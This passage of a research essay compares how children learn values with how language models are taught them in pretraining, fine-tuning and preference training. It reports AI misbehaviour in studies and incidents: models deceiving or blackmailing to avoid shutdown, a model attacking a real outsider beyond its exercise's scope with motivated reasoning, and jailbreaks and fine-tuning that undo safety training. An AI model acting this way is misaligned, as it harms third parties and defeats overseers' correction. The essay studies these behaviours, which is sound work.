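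Some of the evidence fits this. *Do Chinese preschoolers follow adults' suggestions?* suggests that five- and six-year-olds share more than younger children partly because they want recognition more. In Leimgruber's study, five-year-olds were generous when someone could see them. Byrnes's idea of an approval reward would extend the same explanation to people who do the right thing when no one is watching.

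But wanting approval doesn't by itself lead a child to share. Among people who admire a hard bargain, it would lead her to keep the stickers. She needs the value to know what to be ashamed of, so even if a drive supplies all of the motivation, the value still determines what she is motivated to do. The objection also risks becoming true by definition. If any motive strong enough to overcome hunger must be a drive, no evidence could count in favor of values.

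When a taught value conflicts with an inborn drive, both sides may involve drives, one responding to its inborn trigger and the other to something the person has learned. So we should compare how firmly each drive is tied to its trigger. The inborn link is probably harder to break. Nobody can teach a child to stop getting hungry, but a man who would be ashamed to break his fast among some people might be ashamed to keep it among others.

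### Where the argument fails

The claim that a motive holds better because it carries over to more situations is mistaken, because it fails in cases of temptation. The three- and four-year-olds at the museum already had the concept of equal sharing and knew the rule, but they lacked a strong enough reason to follow it when that meant giving something up.

Richer concepts let a value apply to more situations, but people may not act on it in all of them. The contrast between taught values and drives mostly holds, although parents also teach very simple rules, such as "no touch."

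None of this evidence compares the same value taught before and after a child has the concepts for it, so it can't show that late teaching is worse either. It does suggest that how well a value holds depends more on how much a person cares about it than on how broad it is. The values that change least are the ones people care about most, and some of the values people have kept to despite hunger were quite narrow. The prisoners in the Maze, for example, demanded the right to wear their own clothes, among other things.

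## Teaching values to language models early or late in pretraining

Researchers can train several copies of a language model on nearly the same text and vary when they introduce values. Nobody can run the equivalent experiment on a child, because it would mean raising her twice, once with a rule from her first birthday and once with the rule held back until she is five. Four groups published experiments of this kind on language models in 2026. Their main models had between 1.7 and 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers (also called weights) that store what a model has learned, and were far smaller than the leading commercial models.

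A model can usually explain what a promise is before post-training begins to make it honest and helpful.

### Where the comparison with children fails

A language model starts as random numbers, with no inborn drives, and a training procedure adjusts those numbers to predict text better. Every child, by contrast, has some inborn social circuitry, though researchers disagree about how much a child needs.

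A value taught to a model late in training competes with other people's values, which fill the text it has read since training began. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) makes this point about post-training, which always works on a model whose behavior pretraining has already shaped. Some of the pretraining text is about AI, including fiction about machines that lie and refuse to be switched off. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, gave models a choice between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving people to avoid a shutdown. After ordinary pretraining, a model chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time. The figure fell to 31 percent when the researchers removed most discussion of AI from the pretraining text.

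Pretraining can also affect the feedback that a model gets later. During post-training, developers often score the model's answers with a reward model, which is usually built from a pretrained language model too. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models keep preferences from the pretrained models they were built from. One built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to words like "Wonder", while one built on Meta's Llama favored words like "LOVE".

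In the Iowa studies, a good early relationship with a parent predicted a stronger conscience. A model also has no caregiver, and the ratings in post-training change its weights whether or not it has any relationship with the raters.

Finally, later training can rewrite a model's weights. Many East Germans kept their views on the welfare state long after reunification, but *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang et al., 2026) cites research in which ten harmful examples were enough to undo a model's safety training.

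### Raising a model instead of training it

In 1950, Alan Turing suggested building a "child machine" and educating it, which he thought might be easier than programming an adult mind. Model Raising, a proposal by Aydin and colleagues, is to teach values from the start of pretraining. In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) see this as a revival of Turing's idea.

Aydin and colleagues want a single "I" in the training text because a model otherwise learns to imitate countless authors without being encouraged to be anyone in particular. *Moby Dick* might begin with the "I" remarking that it is reading the novel today. A dry article on forestry might become a talk with a kind grandfather, who explains how to look after a forest and why people should. Definitions of honesty would come early in training, historical cases of corruption later, and hard dilemmas in journalism or medicine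 last.

They expect this to make values harder to remove. If the model has acquired all its knowledge through an "I" that also holds the values, it may be hard to use that knowledge without them. That is plausible, but a model that learns to predict *Moby Dick* must still learn how Captain Ahab talks, so it would presumably keep some ability to speak as characters whose values its developers dislike.

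Nobody could rewrite that much text by hand, so existing models would have to do it. Users can talk these models out of their values fairly easily, but Aydin and colleagues don't think this matters, because nobody would try this while the models were rewriting text in a laboratory. However, if an existing model has mistaken values even when nobody provokes it, a new model could pick them up.

The plan also has practical drawbacks. A developer would have to choose the values before training began, and the model would be harder to adapt to other purposes. Many developers also start from a model someone else released, as *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* notes, and can't change the data it was pretrained on. Drechsler and Plump add that the proposal leaves open how to check which values the model absorbed. Aydin and colleagues don't think the values need to be written as a formal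 code, since children can become decent people without being able to recite the rules they follow.

### Choices in moral dilemmas

Aydin and two of his co-authors later helped test a modest version of the idea. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) started with 500 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one) and used another model to insert a first-person comment into about a tenth of the documents. Each comment responded to the passage before it in light of a written constitution, whose 35 articles cover subjects such as honesty, harm and manipulation. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about half a percent of the training text.

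One model with 3 billion parameters was trained on the comments throughout pretraining. Another was trained on the same comments only during *midtraining*, a stage late in pretraining or just after it that uses selected data. A third was not trained on the comments at all. All three then went through the same post-training on 300,000 example conversations.

The researchers tested the models on dilemmas that the training hadn't targeted. In one, an AI discovers that someone has fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug. It can report this, or hide it so that patients keep getting the drug. Hiding it counts as deception, so it is the risky choice. The model that had seen comments from the start made risky choices about 19 percentage points less often than the model that saw them late, and 18 points less often than the model that saw none. The late comments therefore didn't help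 on these dilemmas.

The early model also put truthfulness and justice first across the dilemmas, while the other two put first learning and creativity, which the constitution doesn't mention.

In a smaller version of the experiment, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the early model's lead over the late one on risky choices was only about 4 points. On the hardest questions about the constitution itself, the lead grew from about 7 points in the smaller version to 14 in the larger one. This is encouraging for early teaching, but the comparison covers only two sizes. The larger model was also trained on five times as much text, so it isn't clear whether model size or the amount of text made the difference.

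Minder and colleagues found that early teaching gave the model an advantage in the dilemmas only when the example answers in post-training used the same reflective first-person voice as the comments. The advantage did not appear when they used ordinary answers to the same prompts. To test whether anything learned in pretraining could reach the finished assistant by itself, they removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The early model still cited that article about a fifth as often as it would have with those examples included, while a model that had seen no comments never cited it.

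The first-person voice seems to have mattered in pretraining as well. The smaller models did little better on questions about the constitution when trained with third-person comments or plain summaries than when trained with no comments. This is the best evidence so far for the single "I" that Aydin and colleagues propose.

Minder and colleagues tested only one fairly short kind of post-training, so their conclusion that post-training can't install values a model didn't learn in pretraining is too strong. In an exception to their main result, the model with no comments made the fewest risky choices on dilemmas about whether an AI should resist people who want to modify it. This could be chance, since each model had only one training run, but it matters because developers who might choose the wrong values at the start would particularly want a model that lets them correct it.

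Tice and colleagues found that late teaching had much stronger effects. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. For some models, about 1 percent of this text was invented documents about AIs that face high-stakes decisions and behave well. These included news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction passages, and they explained why the AI had rejected the alternative. In one test question, an AI that is designing its successor must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own.

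All the models then had identical post-training. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model that had read only ordinary text. Two other models read such documents only late in training. The shares of misaligned choices were:

| When the model read about well-behaved AIs | Before post-training | After post-training | After, with the instruction |
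|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Throughout | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Only in midtraining | 6% | 24% | 14% |
| Only in an extra 1 billion tokens after midtraining | 1% | 15% | 9% |

The model in the last row ended up doing about as well as the one trained on the documents throughout, with only about a tenth as many of them. A developer who already has a pretrained model could therefore improve it with little extra training. But the effects of late training also faded more. After post-training, the last model went from 1 percent to 15 percent, while the model trained on the documents throughout went only from 9 to 13. Tice and colleagues suspect that their post-training was partly responsible, because its safety examples covered misuse, such as requests for toxic content, and not an AI seeking power or deceiving people.

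Random guessing would give 50 percent on these questions, so before post-training the model that never read the documents did little better than chance. The researchers had written the documents to match the situations in 2,671 of their 4,174 questions, but before post-training the improvement was just as large on the remaining questions. Stories about kind AIs in everyday settings worked much less well, though, so the models may have learned how an AI behaves in a certain type of crisis rather than adopting a general value.

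### Refusing harmful requests

Early teaching has less of an advantage when the aim is to stop people from misusing a model. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse, such as by asking it to play a character without rules. In Minder and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on the comments only in midtraining resisted jailbreaks at least as well as the model trained on them from the start.

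Refusing requests and choosing well in dilemmas seem to be partly separate abilities. In one test, the researchers altered the models' weights to erase an internal pattern they rely on to refuse requests. Every model became easy to misuse, but the model taught values early still did best on the dilemmas.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, studied refusals by varying the starting point more finely. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and began adding safety text at the start, after 20 percent of the tokens or after 60 percent. This text included harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger and examples of polite refusals of harmful requests. In one set of models, it also included a marker that flagged harmful content. Before the starting point, the models trained only on benign text,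 and a fourth model did so throughout.

The models whose values training began 20 or 60 percent of the way through pretraining were the safest in ordinary use, both straight after pretraining and after training to follow instructions. The model trained only on benign text was the least safe straight after pretraining. Its training data contained little harmful content, but also no examples of anyone recognizing a harmful request and refusing it.

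Li and colleagues used a toy world of invented drugs to show why benign text isn't enough. They trained a small model on what each drug does, including its dangerous side effects, but removed every passage that started from a harmful effect and named a drug that causes it. A model trained on "drug B leads to heart failure" can still infer what to recommend to a poisoner. When the researchers forced the first word of its answer so that it couldn't begin by refusing, it gave the harmful information 31 percent of the time.

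The best time to introduce the safety text in Sam and colleagues' experiment changed when the models generated answers with a search procedure. Models that had learned the marker could use it to predict when a sentence was becoming harmful, and the procedure then replaced that sentence with a safer one. With this procedure, models that had seen the safety text from the beginning were usually safest, because they had had the most practice connecting the marker with harmful content. But against jailbreaks built from optimized strings of characters, the procedure worked best in models that had started after 20 or 60 percent of pretraining.

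Sam and colleagues suggest that a delayed start may work well in ordinary use because the model first learns language and general knowledge. Safety text that comes too early might teach it only crude rules, whereas later text can build on concepts it already has. This explanation is close to the claim that values hold better when a learner has the concepts first, but the experiment didn't test it. The models with a delayed start were also trained on less safety text in total. That difference can't fully explain the result, because neither the models with the most safety text nor the model with none were the safest in ordinary use.

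The early phase was also unusual because it included almost none of the insults, fraud and violence that are common in real pretraining text. Before the safety text began, the models were more like children with a sheltered infancy than untaught children. So the results don't show that a developer can safely use ordinary text for the first 60 percent of pretraining.

### What survives more training

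Developers and customers often train a finished model further for a particular job, which is known as *fine-tuning*. Sam and colleagues fine-tuned their models on school mathematics problems unrelated to safety. They write in their abstract that starting after 20 to 60 percent often gives the strongest protection, and that the benefit is clearest after this kind of fine-tuning. But according to the caption to their graph of these results, starting at 0 or 20 percent worked best in ordinary use, and in the main text they favor roughly 20. This test is therefore weak evidence for waiting until 60 percent.

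Minder and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching. This raised the success rate of plainly worded harmful requests from about 2 percent to between 20 and 60 percent, and models taught values from the start had no clear advantage. All the models also did worse on the dilemmas, but those taught early kept their lead. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry lessons prevented most of the damage. A term of chemistry would be unlikely to make a child willing to help with a crime, but she would also be hearing about right and wrong from other people throughout the term.

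Li and colleagues compared training a behavior in both pretraining and post-training with training it only in post-training. They split 100 billion tokens of educational text into passages of up to about 100 words and added a verdict after each one, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" followed by the type of harm. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to produce these verdicts along with the text, first in pretraining and again in post-training. The model stopped writing when it labeled its own text unsafe. They trained another model on the verdicts only in post-training.

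The model that learned in both stages recognized 91 percent of unsafe answers, compared with 80 percent for the model that learned only in the late stage. It also raised slightly more false alarms. Both models still performed well after the researchers fine-tuned them on harmless mathematics. When the researchers fine-tuned them on harmful requests with harmful answers, the late-only model soon stopped checking its own answers, while the other mostly continued to do so.

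This result depended on the developer staying in control, because anyone who can download a model's weights can leave out two measures the researchers used. They had mixed about 30 of the original post-training examples into the new data and prompted the model to begin each answer with a check. Without these measures, attacks on the model that had learned in both stages succeeded 80 percent of the time after harmful fine-tuning, compared with 7 percent with them, and 21 percent of the time after harmless fine-tuning, compared with zero.

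The model that learned in both stages was also trained on far more text, so the comparison can't separate the effect of learning early from the effect of learning more.

Bad examples can also have lasting effects, but the evidence on when they do the most damage is contradictory. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), some models began with text that was 80 percent misaligned, and the share gradually fell to 5 percent. After fine-tuning meant to correct them, they were about as misaligned as models whose share had stayed at 80 percent. The researchers repeated the training 20 times from different random starting points, so this is unlikely to be an accident of one run.

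Tice and colleagues found almost the opposite with documents about badly behaved AIs. After post-training with the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, a model that read these documents throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 21 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for a model that read only ordinary text. A model that read them only at the very end scored 43 percent. Perhaps long exposure gave the first model a clear idea of misbehavior, which post-training could then suppress. But these documents made up about 1 percent of its text, not 80 percent, and a small dose of bad examples may have quite different effects from a large one.

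### Why the results seem to conflict

Part of the disagreement is about words. The four experiments use "late" for very different points in training:

| Experiment | Main model | Text in pretraining and midtraining | Latest start tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam and colleagues | 1.7 billion parameters | 600 billion tokens | After 60 percent of pretraining |
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | After midtraining |
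| Minder and colleagues | 3 billion | 500 billion | Midtraining |
| Li and colleagues | 1.7 billion | 100 billion | Post-training |

A model that started after 60 percent in Sam and colleagues' experiment still had 240 billion tokens of training left, more than twice as much text as Li and colleagues used in all of pretraining. Li and colleagues' finding that behavior learned late is easy to erase refers to behavior learned only in post-training, so it doesn't contradict Tice and colleagues' finding that documents at the end of pretraining work well.

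The experiments also measured different things. A late start did best when the test closely matched the training, as with refusals or questions about the same crises that the documents described. An early start helped most when the models had to apply a principle to a new kind of case, such as the fabricated drug trial. The reason may be that broad values need practice in many contexts, and pretraining covers far more subjects than any later stage. This explanation is tentative because the experiments also used different teaching material. For example, Minder and colleagues used a character's reactions to what it read, while Tice and colleagues described what other AIs had done.

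It isn't clear whether the advantage of early teaching grows or shrinks in larger models. It grew with scale in Minder and colleagues' dilemmas. Li and colleagues tested models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. Among those taught only in post-training, the larger models were much better at recognizing unsafe answers, though they never quite caught up with models taught earlier. Large models may need less practice to learn a simple judgment such as "unsafe" but still need a lot to learn a set of priorities.

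None of the four experiments included the long reinforcement learning that developers now use to improve a model's reasoning. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes one related study in which the effects of midtraining lasted through reinforcement learning, and another in which they tended to disappear when the model learned to reason.

Even the models that start earliest in these experiments learn values alongside concepts, much as children do, and the experiments compare that with learning values afterwards. In its first few thousand steps, a model is still learning which words tend to follow one another and can't understand a comment about honesty. The comments continue for the rest of pretraining, so it meets most of them after it can make sense of them. Sam and colleagues' models lost nothing in ordinary use by missing the first fifth of the safety text, which suggests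 that the very beginning isn't crucial for refusals. None of the four groups stopped the lessons once they had begun. To find out whether the very beginning matters for broader values, researchers could give one model its comments only in the first fifth of pretraining and another only in the last fifth.

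## How well values taught after pretraining hold

Few developers can afford to repeat pretraining just to teach a value earlier, so most teach values in post-training. How well those values hold depends partly on the kind of post-training and on the training that came before it.

### Copying answers and earning rewards

*Supervised fine-tuning* is the kind of post-training that uses examples, each pairing a request with a good answer. Training makes each word of the answer more probable, just as pretraining does with ordinary text. The model learns to imitate whatever the answers contain, including any opinions in them.

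In reward-based training, the model writes its own answers, and the procedure makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Many versions also penalize the model for moving far from its starting point, so that training maximizes

reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where a larger β keeps the model closer to its earlier behavior. A related method, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), needs no separate score. It uses pairs of answers in which someone preferred one to the other, and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

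When a model learns only from its own answers, reward can strengthen only what it already does at least occasionally. If the model never admits a mistake, there is no admission to reward, but an example can show it one.

### Where a model's stances come from

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) saved copies of four models, each with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, at intervals during post-training to find out which stage gives a model its views. Each copy answered 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and another model judged whether each answer was supportive, neutral or opposed.

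Training on examples changed the models' stances quickly. After training on WildChat, a set of real conversations with an earlier chatbot, a small Llama model was 38 percentage points more likely to answer neutrally about immigration. Nearly all of that change came in the first tenth of training. About 72 percent of the relevant answers in WildChat are neutral. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions with mostly supportive answers, became 15 points more likely to support immigration. Both sets are meant to teach models to follow instructions, and any views on immigration in them are incidental.

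Preference training on two popular datasets usually moved these stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues think this is because the preferred and rejected answers in such data differ mostly in style, such as length or tone. They tested this by writing pairs of answers that took opposite sides. Training with DPO on the supportive answers as the preferred ones made a model that already leaned toward supporting immigration 53 points more likely to support it. A method that penalizes moving away from the starting model hardly changed the model's stance, though reducing the penalty's weight, β, allowed more change.

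The paper calls the effect of ordinary preference data minimal, which slightly understates it. On climate change, two of the three methods raised supportive stances by 20 and 27 points, more than the Alpaca examples did on immigration.

In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind reported a similar result for much larger models. They gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only the example-based part of post-training. These models scored much like the finished products on tests of safety and of how they choose in dilemmas. The researchers warned that other companies' models may not work the same way.

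### Undoing a preference

If examples set a model's values, more examples might also remove them. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested this with American survey questions on which most Democrats choose one answer and most Republicans another. They measured a model's leaning with an agreement score:

agreement = D ÷ (D + R)

D is the number of answers that match the Democratic majority, and R is the number that match the Republican majority. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and matches the Democrats on 54, the Republicans on 36 and neither on 10. Its score is 54 ÷ (54 + 36) = 0.6. A score of 0.5 means the model leans toward neither party.

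Training tended to exaggerate any imbalance in the data. For example, if 70 percent of the training answers were Democratic, a model would typically score above 0.7 on the questions it was trained on. The exaggeration mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, but they still leaned the same way.

The researchers then used examples to give 11 copies of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters different leanings, from 0.00 to 0.99, and tried to bring each copy back to 0.5 with a second round of examples. Every copy returned to balance when the new answers were split roughly evenly, somewhere between 40–60 and 60–40.

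DPO preserved more of the old preference. Training on an even split of answers left the copies close to where they had started, and the most one-sided copies needed a clear majority of opposing answers to get back to 0.5. The third method, GRPO, has a model answer the same question several times and rewards the better answers. Some copies trained this way never got back to 0.5, even when all the training data favored the other party, probably because a copy that always gives the Democratic answer never produces a Republican one that GRPO can reward.

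Examples are the most powerful way to instill a preference and also the most reliable way to remove it. A preference may survive reward-based training only because that training never produced an alternative.

### The same preference with a different past

Two models can have the same agreement score but differ in how easily they change. All the models in the table below favored Democratic answers after two stages of training. The figures are the shares of those answers that switched to the Republican one after each kind of pressure:

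| Preference after the first stage | Prompt demanded the Republican answer | Researchers weakened the last stage's changes | Further training on Republican answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 39% | 13% | 29% |
| Democratic | 14% | 1% | 26% |
| Republican | 2% | 59% | 37% |

Models that started out neutral were the easiest to sway with a prompt, perhaps because the evenly split examples had taught them that either answer was acceptable. Models that switched from Republican to Democratic hardly responded to the prompt, but they reverted most easily when the researchers changed their weights.

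The 59 percent isn't very surprising, because weakening the last stage moves a model back toward what it was before. Further training is a fairer test, and there the gap was modest after two stages but large after three. Models that had switched from favoring Republican answers to favoring Democratic ones changed 83 percent of their answers, compared with 28 percent for models that had favored Democratic answers from the first stage. The earlier preference may remain after a model learns the later one, much as rats' fear of a tone can return after they have learned that it is harmless.

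These figures come from one model and one topic, and choosing a party's answers in a survey is very different from being honest when it matters. Still, they suggest that a developer who tests only the final model can miss how easily its values will change.

### Cheese for two different reasons

An example shows what to do but not why, so a model can learn the wrong lesson even from a correct one. A child has the same problem when her parents shout "Don't!" as she throws a block.

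In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this problem by explaining the lesson first. Between pretraining and the example conversations, they trained models on invented documents that discussed a *model spec*, or constitution, in which a developer describes how a model should behave.

In the simplest experiment, two copies of a Llama model read documents explaining a set of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to a concern for affordability, and the other's to a fondness for American things. Both copies then received identical training on the cheese preferences. Afterward, their preferences on other subjects followed the explanation each had read. The first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

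The method also helped in a more serious test. The model handles email for a fictional company, discovers that the company may replace it, and can prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data. The spec explained, among other things, how a fear of being shut down can distort judgment. Together, the documents and the example conversations cut harmful choices from 68 to 5 percent in one model and from 54 to 7 percent in another. Without the documents, examples with written reasoning left the rates at 48 and 14 percent. But with enough of these examples, the second model did about as well without the documents, so reading the reasons first may mainly reduce the number of examples needed.

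Li and colleagues also compared explanations with more detailed rules. One spec had five bare rules. A second explained the values behind each rule, and a third, as long as the second, split the rules into many smaller ones. Both longer specs worked better than the bare rules. Explanations did more than extra rules to reduce one fault, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful act. In one model, the rate fell from 20 percent to 2 percent with explanations and to 12 percent with extra rules. Explanations therefore help, but some of the benefit comes from the added detail.

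### Refusing, explaining and giving advice

Anthropic has used reasons in training its commercial Claude models. In earlier tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace this mainly to a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. In their account, when the model was placed in a dramatic story where it could act on its own, it followed what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs in stories behave. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

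They trained copies of Sonnet 4 on several kinds of conversation and averaged the results of three tests, covering blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime:

| Additional training | Amount of text | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI declining to misbehave | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
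| More examples with ethical reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The first set of examples closely resembled the tests, and the AI behaved well in every one, but they helped only a little. Adding reasons helped much more. The reasoning was part of the answer a user would see, not hidden thinking.

The advice conversations are the most interesting case because they are so unlike the tests. In each one, a person who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight asks Claude what to do. Claude faces no dilemma itself and only gives advice. Training on these conversations worked about as well as training on 28 times as much text that resembled the tests, and the resulting model also did better in a broader assessment of misbehavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the tests,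 almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

It is less certain that the reasons made the difference. The researchers got answers with ethical reasoning by instructing a model to be transparent, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, then removed the instructions before training. The answers therefore probably contained better principles as well as more explanation. For the advice conversations, a model also rewrote each answer to fit Claude's constitution more closely. Training on mediocre advice about ethics is evidently not enough, because without the rewriting the rate of misaligned choices was 19 percent, hardly better than with no additional training.

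Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, which reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. To test whether the effects of such training last, they put four versions of a smaller Claude model through reinforcement learning. The versions trained on the constitution documents kept their advantage throughout. But the reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness, so it reinforced the earlier training. Rewarding models for finishing a task by any means would have been a harder test, and the researchers don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if cheating were rewarded.

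### What an explanation does for a child

Parents who use induction also give reasons, by telling a child how her behavior affected someone. This resembles the training experiments in one respect, because in both cases a reason helps the learner choose among the rules that fit an example. The cheese experiment shows this more clearly than any study of parents could, because the two models' lessons were identical apart from the reasons.

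Other parts of the comparison rest only on calling both processes "teaching why." In Hoffman's theory, explanations rely on the distress that a child already feels when someone cries. These experiments don't show that a model has any such feeling. The training makes certain reasons, and the choices that go with them, more probable.

The learner's role also differs. A child listens to her father explain why she shouldn't push people, but a model trained on advice conversations learns to produce the explanation, like an older sister telling a younger one why pushing is wrong. The studies also measured different kinds of success. In Kuczynski's experiment, children who heard a reason followed the same rule better when they were alone. He didn't test situations that the training never mentioned, which is where models have shown their best results.

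### Narrow lessons that spread

Training can also have unwanted effects on unrelated behavior. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws also changed its answers to questions unrelated to code. It sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans. When the requests in the training data were for flawed code to use in a computer security class, this wider change didn't appear. As with the cheese, the apparent reason for the behavior affected what the model learned.

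Values can spread even through training data that doesn't mention them. Liu and colleagues had models with political leanings answer 5,000 questions from each of three sets, one of them school mathematics, and trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models trained on answers from Democratic-leaning models ended up more Democratic than those trained on answers from Republican-leaning ones, whichever set the questions came from. Removing visibly bad examples may not be enough to prevent this, since the Google DeepMind team found that filtering unwanted behavior out of example data often works surprisingly poorly.

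By late 2026, researchers were studying this kind of spread as a general effect of training, not only a result of bad examples. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained four models separately on each of 49 values from Anthropic's constitution and measured how this changed their behavior on 66 values. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that a model achieves. A model that sided with a value in 60 percent of conflicts before training and 80 percent afterwards gained 20 of a possible 40 points, so its score is 0.5. A decline gets a negative score.

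Training a model on one value affected others in ways that were hard to predict. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values correlated only .05 with how much training on one affected the other. Similarity between the models' internal activity as they applied the two values correlated .45, while the best possible result for this kind of method was about .89. How alike two values sound to people is therefore a poor guide to whether they will change together in a model. The paper cites one study in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

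### Calling an attack harmful and carrying it out

A model can also state a value correctly and act against it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with a simulated target and access to the real internet. In one run, the model tried to attack the real maintainer of a public software project, who was unconnected to the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports actions outside the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs, with the usual cyber safeguards switched off. According to AISI (2026), the attack caused no real-world harm.

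In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later recreated the situation in a simulation. They stopped the model just before the attack and edited the summary of its work so far to include as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider. Then they either let it continue or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

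After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But with all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in three of 25 runs. Six of the seven models they compared, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, often attacked in circumstances where they called the attack harmful when asked. This gap between answers and actions depended partly on the wording of the question, and was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real.

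Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the training may have generalized better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. This fits Kutasov and colleagues' explanation of the blackmail. But Anthropic had used their methods on its commercial models since Opus 4.5, so Mythos 5 had probably received lessons that gave reasons too, and if it had, the reasons weren't enough.

Asking a model about harm also draws its attention to harm. In the runs where a model attacked, its written reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people only 11 to 57 percent of the time, depending on the model. In the other attacks, the model may never have applied what it could have said about harm if asked.

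Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. The clearly invalid arguments always supported the conclusion that let the attack continue. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favored finishing tasks, but they had no access to the training data. Anthropic, investigating a separate incident, could not find a single cause in its training either.

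Children who say they should share their stickers and then keep them show a similar gap. But these children clearly want the stickers, and they don't usually justify keeping them by arguing that the other child is imaginary. It is much less clear what Mythos 5 wanted, if it wanted anything.

Later Claude models did better. Across 100 new simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, compared with 1 percent for Opus 5 and none for Opus 5.5. The newer models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, while Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models' values hold better or the models behave well because they suspect a test, as a child might leave toys alone because her mother is in the next room.
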